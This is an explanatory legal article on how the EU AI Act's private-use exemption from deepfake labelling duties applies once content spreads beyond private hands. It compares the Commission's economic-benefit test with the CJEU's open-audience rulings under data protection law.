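# Private-use exemptions in AI content rules, and what happens when private content spreads

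## What private-use exemptions are and how content leaves private hands

A private-use exemption frees people from a legal duty when they act for private, non-professional purposes. EU data protection law has had one since 1995, and copyright law in many countries lets people copy works for their own use at home. Rules on AI-generated content now include such exemptions. The main European example is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires suppliers of AI systems, and people who use these systems professionally, to disclose that certain pictures, recordings and texts come from AI. People who use AI only in their private lives do not have this duty under the Act.

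Private-use exemptions are simple to apply while content stays private, but digital files often spread. Someone can make a video for five relatives, and a day later strangers may be watching it without knowing who made it or how. The exemption holds if courts judge the video by its maker's situation when it was made, but may fail if they judge it by the audience it finally reached. In that case, somebody has to work out who should have told the strangers that the video was fake.

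### From a family chat to the evening news

Suppose Ana, who lives in a small town, uses an AI video tool to play a joke on her family. The video passes through six stages.

- Making: Ana types a description into the tool and gets a realistic clip of the town's mayor announcing the closure of the swimming pool.
- First sharing: she sends the clip to a family chat, where everyone knows that she made it.
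- Forwarding: a cousin sends it on to a neighbourhood group of 200 people, most of whom have never met Ana.
- Publication: a member of the group posts it on a public account. It now has an open audience, meaning an indefinite number of people whom the sender has not chosen.
- Amplification: a platform (an online service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public) recommends the clip to people who were not looking for it.
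- Reuse: a broadcaster shows the clip in one of its own programmes.

In practice, content may skip a stage or return to an earlier one, as when viewers copy a broadcast clip back into their family chats. An AI system generates the content only once. People could also do everything that follows with a genuine recording.

Ana's relatives know that the clip is fake because they know Ana. The cousin knows too, but may not mention it. The group member who posts it publicly may sincerely believe that the pool is closing. The people with the largest audiences therefore tend to know the least about where the clip came from, unless the file itself includes that information.

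In this story, Ana shared the clip only with relatives, and other people spread it further. That makes it a leak, even if her cousin meant no harm and thought Ana would be pleased. If Ana had posted the clip on a public account herself, it would have been deliberate publication. The file and the harm to the mayor could be the same in both cases, but only in the second would Ana have decided to make the clip public. Holding her responsible for a leak would make her answer for her cousin's choice, while excusing her for deliberate publication would apply a private-use exemption to something she chose to show the whole town.

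A lot of sharing falls in between. Ana might send the clip to the group of 200 herself, tell her relatives to pass it on, or post it to a profile that she wrongly believes only friends can see. That last mistake is common enough to matter. Xanthoulis, in *Negotiating the EU Data Protection Reform*, describes how social networks give people a misleading sense of community, which leads them to assume their information will stay private and so to share more of it.

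### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The Act assigns duties by role. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. The company behind the video tool is the provider in Ana's case. Ana chose to use the tool and decided what to do with the result, so she would be a deployer if she had made the clip as a freelance video producer.

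The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, issued on 20 July 2026, provide more detail. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, if Ana had made the clip as an employee of an advertising agency, the agency would be the deployer and Ana would not be a separate one. People and companies that only pass on content someone else generated are not deployers either. This includes the cousin, the group member, the platform and the broadcaster.

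Ana's clip is a deepfake if it meets the definition in Article 3 of the Act, which covers pictures, sound and video that AI has made or altered, that look or sound like someone or something real, such as a person, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the intended and foreseeable audience and its expectations can count in deciding whether content gives a false appearance. A joke shared among people who all know its origin is therefore arguably not yet a deepfake. The members of the neighbourhood group do not know the clip's origin, so the same unaltered clip can deceive them.

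Article 50 sets out the duties, which require two kinds of disclosure, marks and labels. A mark is a machine-readable signal in a file showing that AI made or altered it. It can be signed metadata, which is a record attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that lets software detect tampering, or an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect. A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption across the picture.

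Paragraph 2 of the current text of the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". The methods they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the user's material.

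The deployer is responsible for labelling. Under paragraph 4, deployers of a system that produces a deepfake "shall disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated", and paragraph 5 requires them to do so clearly and no later than a person's first exposure to the content. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work. Paragraph 4 also covers AI-generated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

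A deployer cannot use the provider's mark in place of a label. The European Commission explains that viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools or extra steps. A person scrolling past Ana's clip could not see the mark, even if the provider had applied it correctly.

The private-use exemption appears in the Act twice. Article 3(4) excludes use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" from its definition of a deployer. Article 2(10), on the Act's scope, adds that individuals have no deployer obligations when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". Only Article 2(10) includes the word "purely", but under either wording Ana does not have to label a clip she made to amuse her family. Both provisions depend on the activity in which a person uses the AI system. Neither mentions how many people see the result, whether the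 maker publishes it, or what follows if someone else does, and much of the disagreement about the exemption starts from that gap.

An earlier draft of the exemption was narrower. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a press release on the negotiating position of the member states' governments, describes an exemption for people who use AI for non-professional purposes, "except for the transparency obligations". A Council drafting note links that exception to the duties then in Article 52, the forerunner of Article 50. Under the Council's draft, the exemption would not have released Ana from a duty to label. The final Article 2(10) has no such exception, and given the earlier draft, the omission is unlikely to have been an oversight.

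The exemption removes only the duties of deployers. In the European Commission's example of a personal Christmas card with deepfakes on it, the family need not label the pictures, but the provider of the tool must still mark them. Other EU and national law still applies, so the mayor could sue Ana if the clip met the conditions for defamation.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended the Act to give providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking, so that they could adapt without disrupting that market. The new paragraph 4 of *Article 111* set their deadline at 2 December 2026, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported that the grace period ended that day. Labelling by deployers was not delayed.

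Content made before 2 August 2026 doesn't need to be marked or labelled retroactively, but deployers must label older AI-generated text on matters of public interest if they publish it on or after that date. If Ana made a clip in September 2026 with an older tool, it may lack a mark even though the provider broke no rules. If she made it after 2 December, it should have a mark even if the tool is older. A provider or deployer that fails to meet these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The maximum fines are lower for small and medium-sized firms.

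### Why lawmakers exempt private use

Arguments for private-use exemptions usually start with privacy and the difficulty of enforcement. Xanthoulis, drawing on earlier work by Wong and Savirimuthu, gives both as grounds for the exemption in data protection law. People would regard intrusion into their private social spaces as unjustified, and authorities could not feasibly secure compliance there. The two grounds reinforce each other for AI content, because officials would have to read family chats to enforce a labelling duty in them. Exemptions also protect free expression. Jokes and parodies are part of how people talk to one another, and requiring a notice on each would burden speech that endangers nobody. The expected harm from private use is also low. According to the European Commission, the transparency duties exist to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, fraud and manipulation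 at scale. A clip watched by five people who all know its origin creates very little of that risk.

Once the clip leaves the family chat, some of these reasons weaken more than others. The low-harm argument weakens first, because it depended on a small and informed audience. Jackson observes in *All Quiet on the Domestic Front* that the data protection exemption was inconsequential when the EU adopted it in 1995 and became central to debate only later. By then, social media had allowed private individuals to reach the public. The privacy argument is strong for a family chat but weak for a public account. Enforcement becomes easier in one respect, because anyone can inspect a public post, but an authority that wanted to trace the clip back to Ana would still have to go through the group's messages and the cousin's. The free expression argument keeps its force, because a joke about a mayor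 is political speech and arguably needs more protection in public than in private.

### Where the exemption might stop

People who accept some exemption for private use still disagree about where it should end and who should answer for the content from then on. The main views are these:

- The maker's purpose decides, however far the content spreads, which is how the European Commission reads the AI Act.
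- The exemption ends when content reaches an open audience, a line that EU judges have drawn for the household exemption, the rule that data protection law does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activity.
- A private copy loses its protection when someone puts it to another use, an idea from the private copying exception, the copyright rule that lets individuals copy works for private use without permission.
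- Everyone who posts AI content should declare it, whether they act privately or professionally.
- The companies that make AI tools and the platforms that spread content should carry the duties in place of individuals.
- Some content, such as sexual deepfakes of real people who have not consented, should have no private-use exemption at all.

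## The view that the maker's purpose decides, however far the content spreads

On this view, a private-use exemption depends on why a person used an AI system, not on how many people see the result. The European Commission now reads the AI Act this way. Under this reading, Ana would not have to label her clip of the mayor if she made it for fun, even if she posted it on a public account herself. About ten weeks before settling on this reading, the Commission had proposed the opposite answer for a very similar clip.

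### The economic-benefit test

Paragraph 19 of the European Commission's final guidelines separates private from professional use. An activity is professional if people "gain an economic benefit on a regular basis" from it, or if it is otherwise part of a profession, business, trade, occupation or freelance job. When someone uses AI on behalf of a professional deployer, that deployer's duties apply. Other use by individuals is exempt as long as it is both personal and non-professional.

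The European Commission gives three examples of exempt use: generating deepfakes of members of one's own household, having AI write one's homework, and using AI in a personal capacity "to generate deep fakes disseminated on social media". The last example does not specify who disseminates the deepfakes. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission describes one person who both generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media, and still treats this as a personal activity. Neither text limits the size of the audience or the subject of the deepfake.

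This makes the exemption very wide. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, notes that the exemption could cover a large share of the social media users who make and spread it.

### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

The European Commission published a draft of the guidelines on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June. Paragraph 16 of the *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* contains the same economic-benefit test, word for word. Paragraph 17 adds two limits that are not in the final version.

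The Commission's draft limited the exemption in two ways. Criminal activities could not count as purely personal, even if the person neither sought nor gained any economic benefit. A deepfake that someone made publicly available also fell outside the exemption if it "may have an impact on public discourse on matters of public interest", for example because of its political or economic content. In the Commission's example, a person who made a deepfake of their town's mayor to criticise local policy and shared it publicly on social media had to label it.

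| Point | Draft, May 2026 | Final version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional activity | Regular economic benefit, or other professional or freelance involvement | Same wording |
| "Purely personal" | The person must act in a personal and a non-professional capacity | Same requirement |
| Criminal acts | Never purely personal | No such sentence |
| Public deepfakes that may affect public debate | Not purely personal | No such sentence |
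| Deepfakes of one's own household | Exempt, in the example of Christmas cards for relatives | Exempt, with no mention of who receives them |
| Deepfakes on social media | The maker of the mayor deepfake must label it | Exempt if the maker acts in a personal capacity |
| Other EU and national law | Not mentioned in this passage | Continues to apply |

The deletion about crime may matter less than it seems. Paragraph 18 of the final guidelines refers readers to section 2.5 of the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* for a general explanation of the exemptions. That section contains the same economic-benefit test and the same statement that criminal activities are never purely personal. The Commission may have decided not to repeat that statement. But it did repeat the economic-benefit test, so a defendant could argue that it left out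 the statement on crime deliberately.

The answer could affect Ana because defamation can be a crime in some member states, including Germany. If the 2025 rule still applies and her clip amounts to criminal defamation, she loses the AI Act's exemption. For other unlawful acts, such as breaches of data protection or consumer law, the Commission's 2025 position is that the exemption remains and the other laws also apply.

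The limit on public debate had no counterpart in section 2.5. Its removal, together with the new social media example, is a clear reversal.

Neither the final guidelines nor the question-and-answer page explains the reversal. The Commission says only that comments on the draft and input from member states informed the text. In its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026), it promised a summary report on the responses, which would be the natural place for an explanation.

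Press coverage doesn't fill the gap. Startmag's *AI, here is how the EU watered down the rules on labels*, an Italian news report that draws on Euractiv, attributes the softer final text to pressure from advertisers, who argued that people would stop noticing labels if there were too many. But the changes it describes concern edited backgrounds and the timing of notices in broadcasts, not private users. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm's list of the main changes, leaves out the reversal.

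In its *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations*, the think tank interface asked the Commission to confirm expressly that the exemption does not cover criminal and harmful conduct involving non-consensual sexual deepfakes, such as using them to threaten someone in a private chat. The final guidelines contain no such confirmation.

The reversal may have had a legal reason, though this is only a guess. Article 50 applies the "matters of public interest" condition to AI-generated text, not to deepfakes. The Commission's draft used this condition to decide which private deepfakes needed a label, and a footnote referred readers to the chapter on text for its meaning. Critics could have objected that the Commission was adding a condition for deepfakes that lawmakers had not included.

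### Why purpose might be the right test

The wording of Article 3(4) gives the Commission's view considerable support. It concerns a person "using an AI system", and Ana used the system when she generated the clip. In *To what extent are the transparency obligations of Art. 50(2) and (4)*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Christiansen (2026) applies this reasoning to people who share other people's deepfakes. She argues that they are not deployers, because people use an AI system to create a deepfake, not to disseminate it. This reasoning also favours Ana, because if posting a clip is not a use of the AI system, it cannot change the character of her earlier use.

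Lawmakers also made the labelling duty for text depend on publication but did not do the same for the private-use exemption, which suggests that they left publication out of the exemption deliberately. The Council's abandoned 2022 draft supports the same reading.

Article 3(4) also supports this view because it omits the word "purely", on which the limits in the May draft depended. If a court held that a public post about the mayor was not *purely* personal, Ana could answer that it was still personal and non-professional, so she had never been a deployer and never had a deployer's duties. Wardyński & Partners' *May contain trace amounts of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to labelling, likewise lists whether someone is a deployer as the first issue to settle.

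However, the European Commission's own guidelines weaken the argument from the word "using". In paragraph 12, the Commission explains that a deployer takes responsibility for how the system is used, "including its outputs". Those words were not in the corresponding passage of the 2025 guidelines. Under paragraph 13, a professional deployer outside the EU comes under the labelling duty by posting deepfakes on the globally accessible internet, but not if the content reaches the EU through channels that the deployer could neither foresee nor control. What people do with the output clearly matters for these purposes, and it is hard to see why it should matter for a foreign advertising agency but not for whether Ana's activity is personal.

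Another argument is that the AI Act resembles product safety law, since most of its duties fall on those who supply AI systems or use them professionally. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines refer to the Act's "market-based logic" when explaining why research before a product's launch is exempt. In its consultation response, interface makes the related point that the Act regulates AI systems and their use, while the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and national laws deal with content.

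The Act's enforcement is consistent with this view, since it falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, which traditionally check products. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, questioned whether such authorities had the power to unmask and investigate professionals who use an AI system to communicate on a platform but do not sell AI systems. It suggested that consumer protection authorities might be better placed to enforce any restrictions on professional deepfakes. Neither kind of authority is an obvious choice for investigating content made for private use.

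A purpose test also gives people more certainty. Ana knows why she made the clip and whether she earns money from such clips, but she can't know whether her cousin will forward it. If her duty to label the clip began only when it reached strangers, she would be too late, because she would no longer control the copies and the label must be there when a viewer first sees the clip. This argument is strong for leaks and weaker for deliberate publication. A person who posts to a public account knows that strangers will see the content and can still add a caption. In the draft's mayor example, the maker shared the deepfake publicly herself, so she could have labelled it in time. Her uncertainty was about whether it might affect public debate.

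That condition also raised a problem for free expression. It placed the duty on people who criticised a mayor's decisions, while someone who posted a fake video of a singer falling off a stage might have escaped it. A law that burdens political speech more than gossip needs a good justification. The burden here would have been light, since a caption does not prevent criticism and evident satire needs only a less intrusive disclosure. The greater danger is that people would keep quiet for fear of a fine.

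Finally, the exemption leaves other laws in place, such as those on defamation, fraud and threats. The European Commission added a sentence saying so in paragraph 20 of the final guidelines. But these laws replace only part of what a label would have done, because many of them protect the person in the picture or punish serious deceit, whereas a label protects the audience. Christiansen notes that the labelling duty applies even if the person shown has consented, which she takes as evidence that it serves viewers' freedom of information. If 30 parents cancel swimming lessons because of Ana's clip, the mayor may have a claim against her, but the parents probably don't.

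### Activities that are neither professional nor quite personal

The Commission requires a person to act in both a personal and a non-professional capacity. This implies that some activities are non-professional without being personal. The draft guidelines gave two examples, crime and contributions to public debate, and presented the limit on crime as a consequence of the two-part requirement. The final guidelines keep the requirement but contain no examples of such activities.

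One example of the missing category is a volunteer who makes deepfakes for a residents' campaign. She earns nothing from it, but a campaign to change council policy is hard to call "purely personal". If she acts under the authority of an organisation that is itself a deployer, the organisation has the duty, but if she acts on her own initiative, the Commission's test points to an exemption. On that reading, the test depends almost entirely on money and work, and "purely" has little effect. Courts tend to avoid interpretations that leave a word with no function, and EU judges have already given "purely personal" a narrower meaning in data protection law.

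An example the European Commission gave in 2025 supports the wide reading. A person who uses facial recognition to monitor the entrance to their home remains exempt even if they have to send some of the footage to law enforcement. Material can therefore leave private hands without changing the nature of the activity. But the example is only loosely comparable to social media, because the homeowner has to hand the footage to a single authority, while a person who posts a deepfake chooses to show it to everyone.

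### A hobby account that begins to earn money

Suppose Ana enjoys the attention and opens a public account for fake council announcements. She earns nothing from it for a year, so under the Commission's test she does not have to label any of them, even if 100,000 people follow her. Then the platform starts paying her a monthly share of its advertising revenue. Because she now gains a regular economic benefit, she is a deployer and must label her new deepfakes. The law firm bpv Grigorescu likewise says that a deepfake made for recreation is exempt, but that its maker becomes a deployer once she produces deepfakes for a regular economic benefit, for instance as a freelancer.

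In practice, it is less clear when the change happens. A café might give Ana one free lunch for mentioning it, or viewers might send her small donations in some months and not in others. "Regular" suggests that a single payment is not enough, but the Commission sets no minimum amount or period and does not explain whether the income must come from the deepfakes themselves. Ana might, for example, earn money from cooking videos on the same account and post the fake announcements only as jokes.

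Ana's older clips may still attract viewers, and therefore income, after her account has become professional. The guidelines do not settle whether she must then label them. The cut-off for content older than the Act's labelling duty offers a loose analogy. For deepfakes, Reed Smith note, that cut-off depends on the date of generation. If the same approach applied here, the clips from her first year would stay exempt even if they earned her money in the second.

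Income is a poor measure of harm. An account with 300 followers that earns €10 a month could have a duty that a hugely popular unpaid account does not. Income is still a practical measure, because payments leave records that an authority can check more easily than a person's motives. The test is therefore workable for deciding who is in business, but much less suited to deciding when an audience needs a warning.

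### A private clip that a political party picks up

Suppose Ana's original clip leaks from the family chat and an opposition party shows it in a campaign video about the pool. Ana made it as a joke, has no connection to the party and earns nothing. She remains exempt under the Commission's test, which seems fair because the party chose to use the clip without asking her.

But the party may not have a labelling duty under the AI Act either, since it only passed the clip on. So a clip in a political campaign could reach voters without anyone having had a duty under Article 50(4) to label it. The party would become a deployer if it used an AI system to turn the clip into a new deepfake. Other laws might also require it to disclose where the clip came from.

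If Ana instead makes the clip on behalf of a party that is itself a deployer, her use comes under the party's duties, even if she is an unpaid volunteer. But the European Commission says that a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether and how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By analogy, a party could ask supporters for funny videos, leave the choice of tools to them, and argue that it had no authority over any AI system. The supporters could then say that they had acted in a personal capacity.

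Political supporters were already publishing deepfakes before the Act was adopted. *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), by Mateusz Łabuz of Chemnitz University of Technology and the Polish foreign ministry, describes how supporters of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis continually published deepfakes ridiculing the rival candidate. It also describes a German deepfake in which the economy minister, Robert Habeck, seemed to announce the closure of all outdoor swimming pools. An EU resident who made and publicly posted such a video would probably have had to label it under the May draft, but under the final guidelines the duty to label depends on whether the maker acted professionally.

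### Disagreement among legal scholars

Soon after the EU had agreed on the Act, Łabuz criticised its lack of a labelling duty for private, non-professional use. In the University of Sydney's *Deep Fakes and the AI Act*, a summary of his 2024 journal article, he calls this a "hole" in the Act and expects platforms to fill it by making individual users label their AI creations. He objects to the legislation itself, so the Commission cannot answer him by interpreting the text better. His objection also suggests that he understood the exemption broadly, as the Commission now does.

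Other scholars think that the text allows a narrower reading. Christiansen's thesis, written before the final guidelines, surveys the commentaries, several of them German:

- Kumkar and Griesel consider the exemption applicable to sharing content on social media.
- Voigt and Hullen support a very broad reading, under which only commercial or freelance use would carry a duty.
- Martini and Becker argue that use stops being private when someone publishes a deepfake in a larger chat group or on a public account.
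- Block would exempt only deepfakes that people create without any intention of publishing them.

Block also looks to the maker's purpose, but asks whether the maker intended to publish, while the Commission asks whether the maker intended to earn. Under Block's test, Ana would stay exempt if her cousin leaked the clip, but not if she had made it for her public account. When she made the clip, she would also know whether she was exempt, so much of the certainty of a purpose test would remain. The drawback is that a person can always claim to have decided to publish only after making the content, and an authority would find that harder to disprove than a claim to have earned nothing.

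Christiansen favours Block's reading. She argues that private individuals are the main danger, because the tools are easy to use and private people have made almost all of the synthetic media intended to cause social harm. Her source for the last claim is a 2019 report, which is weak evidence about who makes deepfakes now because they were much harder to make then. She also argues that makers lose control over where a deepfake goes once they send it to even one person, and this point holds up better. But if losing control were enough to end the exemption, little sharing would be private. Schmitz-Berndt and two co-authors, whom Christiansen cites, warn of this, giving the example of a funny birthday greeting sent to a small circle.

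### How far people can rely on the guidelines

Because the guidelines are not binding, a national judge could decide that a public deepfake of a mayor is not a purely personal activity, much as the Commission proposed in May. The Court of Justice could then settle the question for the whole EU. But the Irish law firm William Fry, in its note on the draft, *Part 1* (2026), expects national authorities to follow the Commission closely and to have to justify any departure. An authority is therefore unlikely to fine Ana for a public joke that earns her nothing, though a court might not agree with the Commission.

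People who look up the rule may find an outdated version of it. William Fry's note describes the exemption as narrow and uses the example of a local politician. A note published by Conventus Law calls it "narrower than it reads" and cites paragraph 17 of the draft. Both notes accurately described the May draft, but the guidelines no longer contain the passages they rely on. A source is describing the draft if it says a private person must label a deepfake of the local mayor because it may affect public debate.

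## The view that the exemption ends when content reaches an open audience

EU judges have considered a question like Ana's in data protection law, and their answer differs from the European Commission's. Since 2003 they have held that an activity is not purely private if it makes information about other people available to an open audience, even if the person has a good motive and earns nothing from it. If the same approach governed the AI Act, Ana would probably have to label a clip she made for her public account, but not one her cousin leaked.

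### The household exemption in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers almost anything people do with information about an identifiable person, including recording, altering and sending it. Whoever decides why and how the information is used is the controller and must meet the law's duties. Ana's clip shows a recognisable mayor, so it contains personal data even though the announcement is invented.

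Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" from the entire regulation.

An EU law's recitals explain its provisions but do not create rules. The one on this exemption, in gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, describes exempt activities as having "no connection to a professional or commercial activity", wording that on its own sounds much like the Commission's economic-benefit test. Its examples include correspondence and social networking, but it covers social networking only within a purely personal or household activity and does not define when a post counts as one. Under the recital, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for private processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on the duties of an online marketplace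 in *Russmedia*.

The CJEU developed its test in five rulings on the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. The GDPR's exemption uses the directive's phrase "purely personal or household activity", so the rulings remain the main guide to what it means.

### Five rulings, from a parish website to YouTube

Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda. In late 1998 she set up web pages at home for parishioners preparing for confirmation. According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), the pages described 18 of her colleagues and their hobbies in mildly humorous terms. They gave some telephone numbers and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her SEK 4,000, about €450, for processing personal data without notifying the data protection authority, handling health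 data and transferring data abroad without permission.

In the CJEU's *Lindqvist* (2003), Lindqvist argued that people who create web pages as a non-profit or leisure activity are outside EU law because they are not engaged in economic activity. The European Commission replied that excluding non-commercial pages could make it seriously difficult to decide which pages the law covers, and might exclude many pages intended to disparage people. That exchange concerned a separate exception, for activities outside EU law, but the Commission's 2026 test for the AI Act relies on much the same distinction between commercial and non-commercial activity.

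The CJEU ruled against Lindqvist on both exceptions. The household exemption covers activities in the course of private or family life, which is "clearly not the case" when someone publishes data online where an indefinite number of people can access them. The judges accepted that her activities were charitable and religious, but still found that the exemption did not apply.

A Finnish company collected public tax records and printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper. A sister company offered the same data by text message for about €2. In *Veropörssi* (2008), also known as *Satamedia*, the CJEU held that the household exemption clearly did not apply because the companies' purpose was to make the data accessible to an unrestricted number of people. The court could have rejected the exemption simply because it covers only individuals, not companies. Its decision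 to rely on the audience instead shows how central that factor had become.

František Ryneš, by contrast, had no audience for his recordings, and only he had direct access to them. After several years of attacks on his family, he fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult in October 2007, he gave the footage to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law, partly because he had filmed passers-by without informing them or getting their consent.

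The CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014) held that the household exemption did not cover the camera. Exceptions to data protection must go no further than strictly necessary, because the law protects a fundamental right to private life. The judges also relied on the word "purely", which means that being personal is not enough to exempt an activity. A camera that covers even part of a public space is "directed outwards from the private setting" of its user. Ryneš did not necessarily have to remove the camera, since the directive allowed authorities to consider his legitimate interest in protecting his family and property.

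The CJEU's *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) concerned notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching from door to door, which could include strangers' names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. The religious community described them as informal personal notes that it had not asked for and did not see. The CJEU held that the preaching, though protected by freedom of religion, was not purely personal, because it aimed to spread the faith to outsiders. The preachers also sent some data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who did not want further visits.

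Sergejs Buivids filmed Latvian police officers while he was making a statement at a police station, then put the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to draw attention to unlawful police conduct. The Latvian data protection agency asked him to remove the video because he had not told the officers why he was processing their data. In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU held that the household exemption did not apply because he had published the video "without restricting access", allowing an indefinite number of people to see it.

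Buivids could still rely on a separate exemption for journalism, which also covers people who are not professional journalists. The Latvian court had to decide whether his sole aim was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. The GDPR's corresponding provision no longer contains the word "solely", so the exemption may be somewhat broader today.

### How the test works

The courts considered who could gain access to the information, and none considered how many people actually did. The Swedish court described Lindqvist's site as accessible to anyone who knew its address. By analogy, if Ana posted her clip at an unadvertised link that worked for anyone who had it, the audience would probably be open even if only six people ever clicked.

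Under *Ryneš*, people can also lose the exemption by collecting information in public spaces, even if they never share it with an audience. This would not affect Ana if she only typed a description into a video tool, but it could affect someone who records passers-by to make deepfakes of them. In *Jehovan todistajat*, the CJEU said that an activity is not purely personal if either its purpose is to reach an unrestricted number of people or it extends even partly into a public space.

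The CJEU also explained that "personal or household" refers to the activity of the person who processes the data, so each person who handles Ana's clip must be assessed separately. Her message to five relatives resembles private correspondence and should remain exempt. The group member who posts the clip publicly loses the exemption for that post. On this reading, the public post does not make Ana's message unlawful.

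The group member could not gain an exemption by arguing that a newspaper had already shown the clip. In *Veropörssi*, the CJEU refused to exempt data that the media had already published, because a general exemption for such data would deprive the law of much of its effect.

### The grandmother's photographs

A Dutch court went further in a family dispute over photographs of three children that their grandmother had posted on social media. The court, in Gelderland, ruled on 13 May 2020, and one of the children had lived with the grandmother for seven years, according to TAGAlliances' *The household exemption in GDPR*. The BBC's *Grandmother ordered to delete Facebook photos under GDPR* reports that the children's mother had asked her several times to delete the pictures from Facebook and Pinterest.

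Techdirt's *Court Tells Grandma To Delete Photos Of Grandkids On Facebook* gives the court's reasoning in English. The grandmother had not shown how she had set up or protected her accounts, and it was unclear whether search engines could find the photographs. The judge also said that photographs on Facebook might spread to third parties. The court therefore did not accept that her activity was purely personal, and ordered her to delete the pictures or pay a daily penalty.

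The points about settings and search engines fit the CJEU's test, since both concern who had access. The point about further spread is harder to reconcile with it. Anyone who receives a digital file can pass it on, so if that possibility were enough to end the exemption, Ana would lose it by sending her clip to the family chat. The exemption would then protect little except files people keep to themselves.

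The ruling is weak authority for such a strict rule. The law firm Schillings describes it as preliminary and notes that courts in other countries may decide differently. The grandmother also didn't show that only 30 relatives and friends could see the photographs. If she had, the judge might have accepted that her activity was personal. An expert told the BBC that the ruling reflected the European Court's position over many years. That is fair for accounts open to everyone, but doubtful where the only risk is that a friend might forward a picture.

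### Friends lists and large closed groups

Regulators have tried to turn the test into advice that people can apply to their own accounts. *What is the household exemption?*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says that personal and recreational uses remain exempt unless the person uses the data in a professional or commercial activity or makes it publicly available.

The EU's data protection authorities had worked on more detailed factors in the Article 29 Working Party, their joint advisory body before the GDPR. In a 2009 opinion on social networks, they suggested that a user might lose the exemption if a profile was open to all members of a network or to search engines. A very large number of contacts, some of whom the user did not know, could also count against it. In 2013, while lawmakers were negotiating the GDPR, the authorities proposed looking at several features together:

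- whether the data reach an indefinite number of people or a limited community of friends, family and acquaintances
- whether the people described have any personal or household relationship with the person posting
- whether the scale and frequency suggest a professional or full-time activity
- whether several people are acting together in an organised way
- whether the activity could harm the people described, including by intruding on their privacy.

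Under these factors, Ana's clip could count as less private than a birthday video even if both went to the same chat, because the mayor is not a friend or relative and the joke could harm him. But these factors were a proposal that lawmakers did not put into the text of the exemption. They also make the result harder to predict than a test based only on access would.

In 2018, a judge in The Hague set a more precise boundary. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judge allowed a mother to post content about her children only on private accounts with no more than 250 friends, all of whom she knew and had authorised. She faced a penalty of €500 for each day she disobeyed, up to €25,000. The court based the order on the children's interests, so 250 is not a general limit for the household exemption. But the order shows that a court can both limit the size of an audience and require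 the person posting to know its members.

Ana's neighbourhood group is a hard case because it has a definite number of members, 200, but she did not choose them and knows few of them. New members may also be able to see old posts. In *Jehovan todistajat*, the CJEU treated data that preachers sent to their congregations as accessible to a "potentially unlimited" number of people. This suggests that a membership requirement alone does not keep an audience closed.

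This table applies both tests to Ana's options, assuming that she earns money only in the last case. Answers in the middle column that include "probably" or "uncertain" are inferences from the rulings.

| How Ana shares the clip | Exempt under the open-audience test? | Exempt under the Commission's economic-benefit test? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with five relatives | Yes | Yes |
| Profile visible to 80 friends she knows | Probably | Yes |
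| Closed group of 200, mostly strangers | Uncertain | Yes |
| Group that anyone can join | Probably not | Yes |
| Public account | No | Yes |
| Closed channel with 40 regular paying subscribers | No, because it is commercial | No |

### Objections to the open-audience test

Critics object most strongly to the duties that follow when a person loses the exemption. The GDPR then treats that person as a controller, a role lawmakers designed largely with organisations in mind. A controller needs a legal ground for using the data and often has to inform the people concerned. Few grandparents sharing family photographs would know how to meet the GDPR's strict conditions for valid consent. Reed Smith's *When your grandma breaches the GDPR* warns that, because of these conditions, requiring consent for such photographs has far-reaching consequences.

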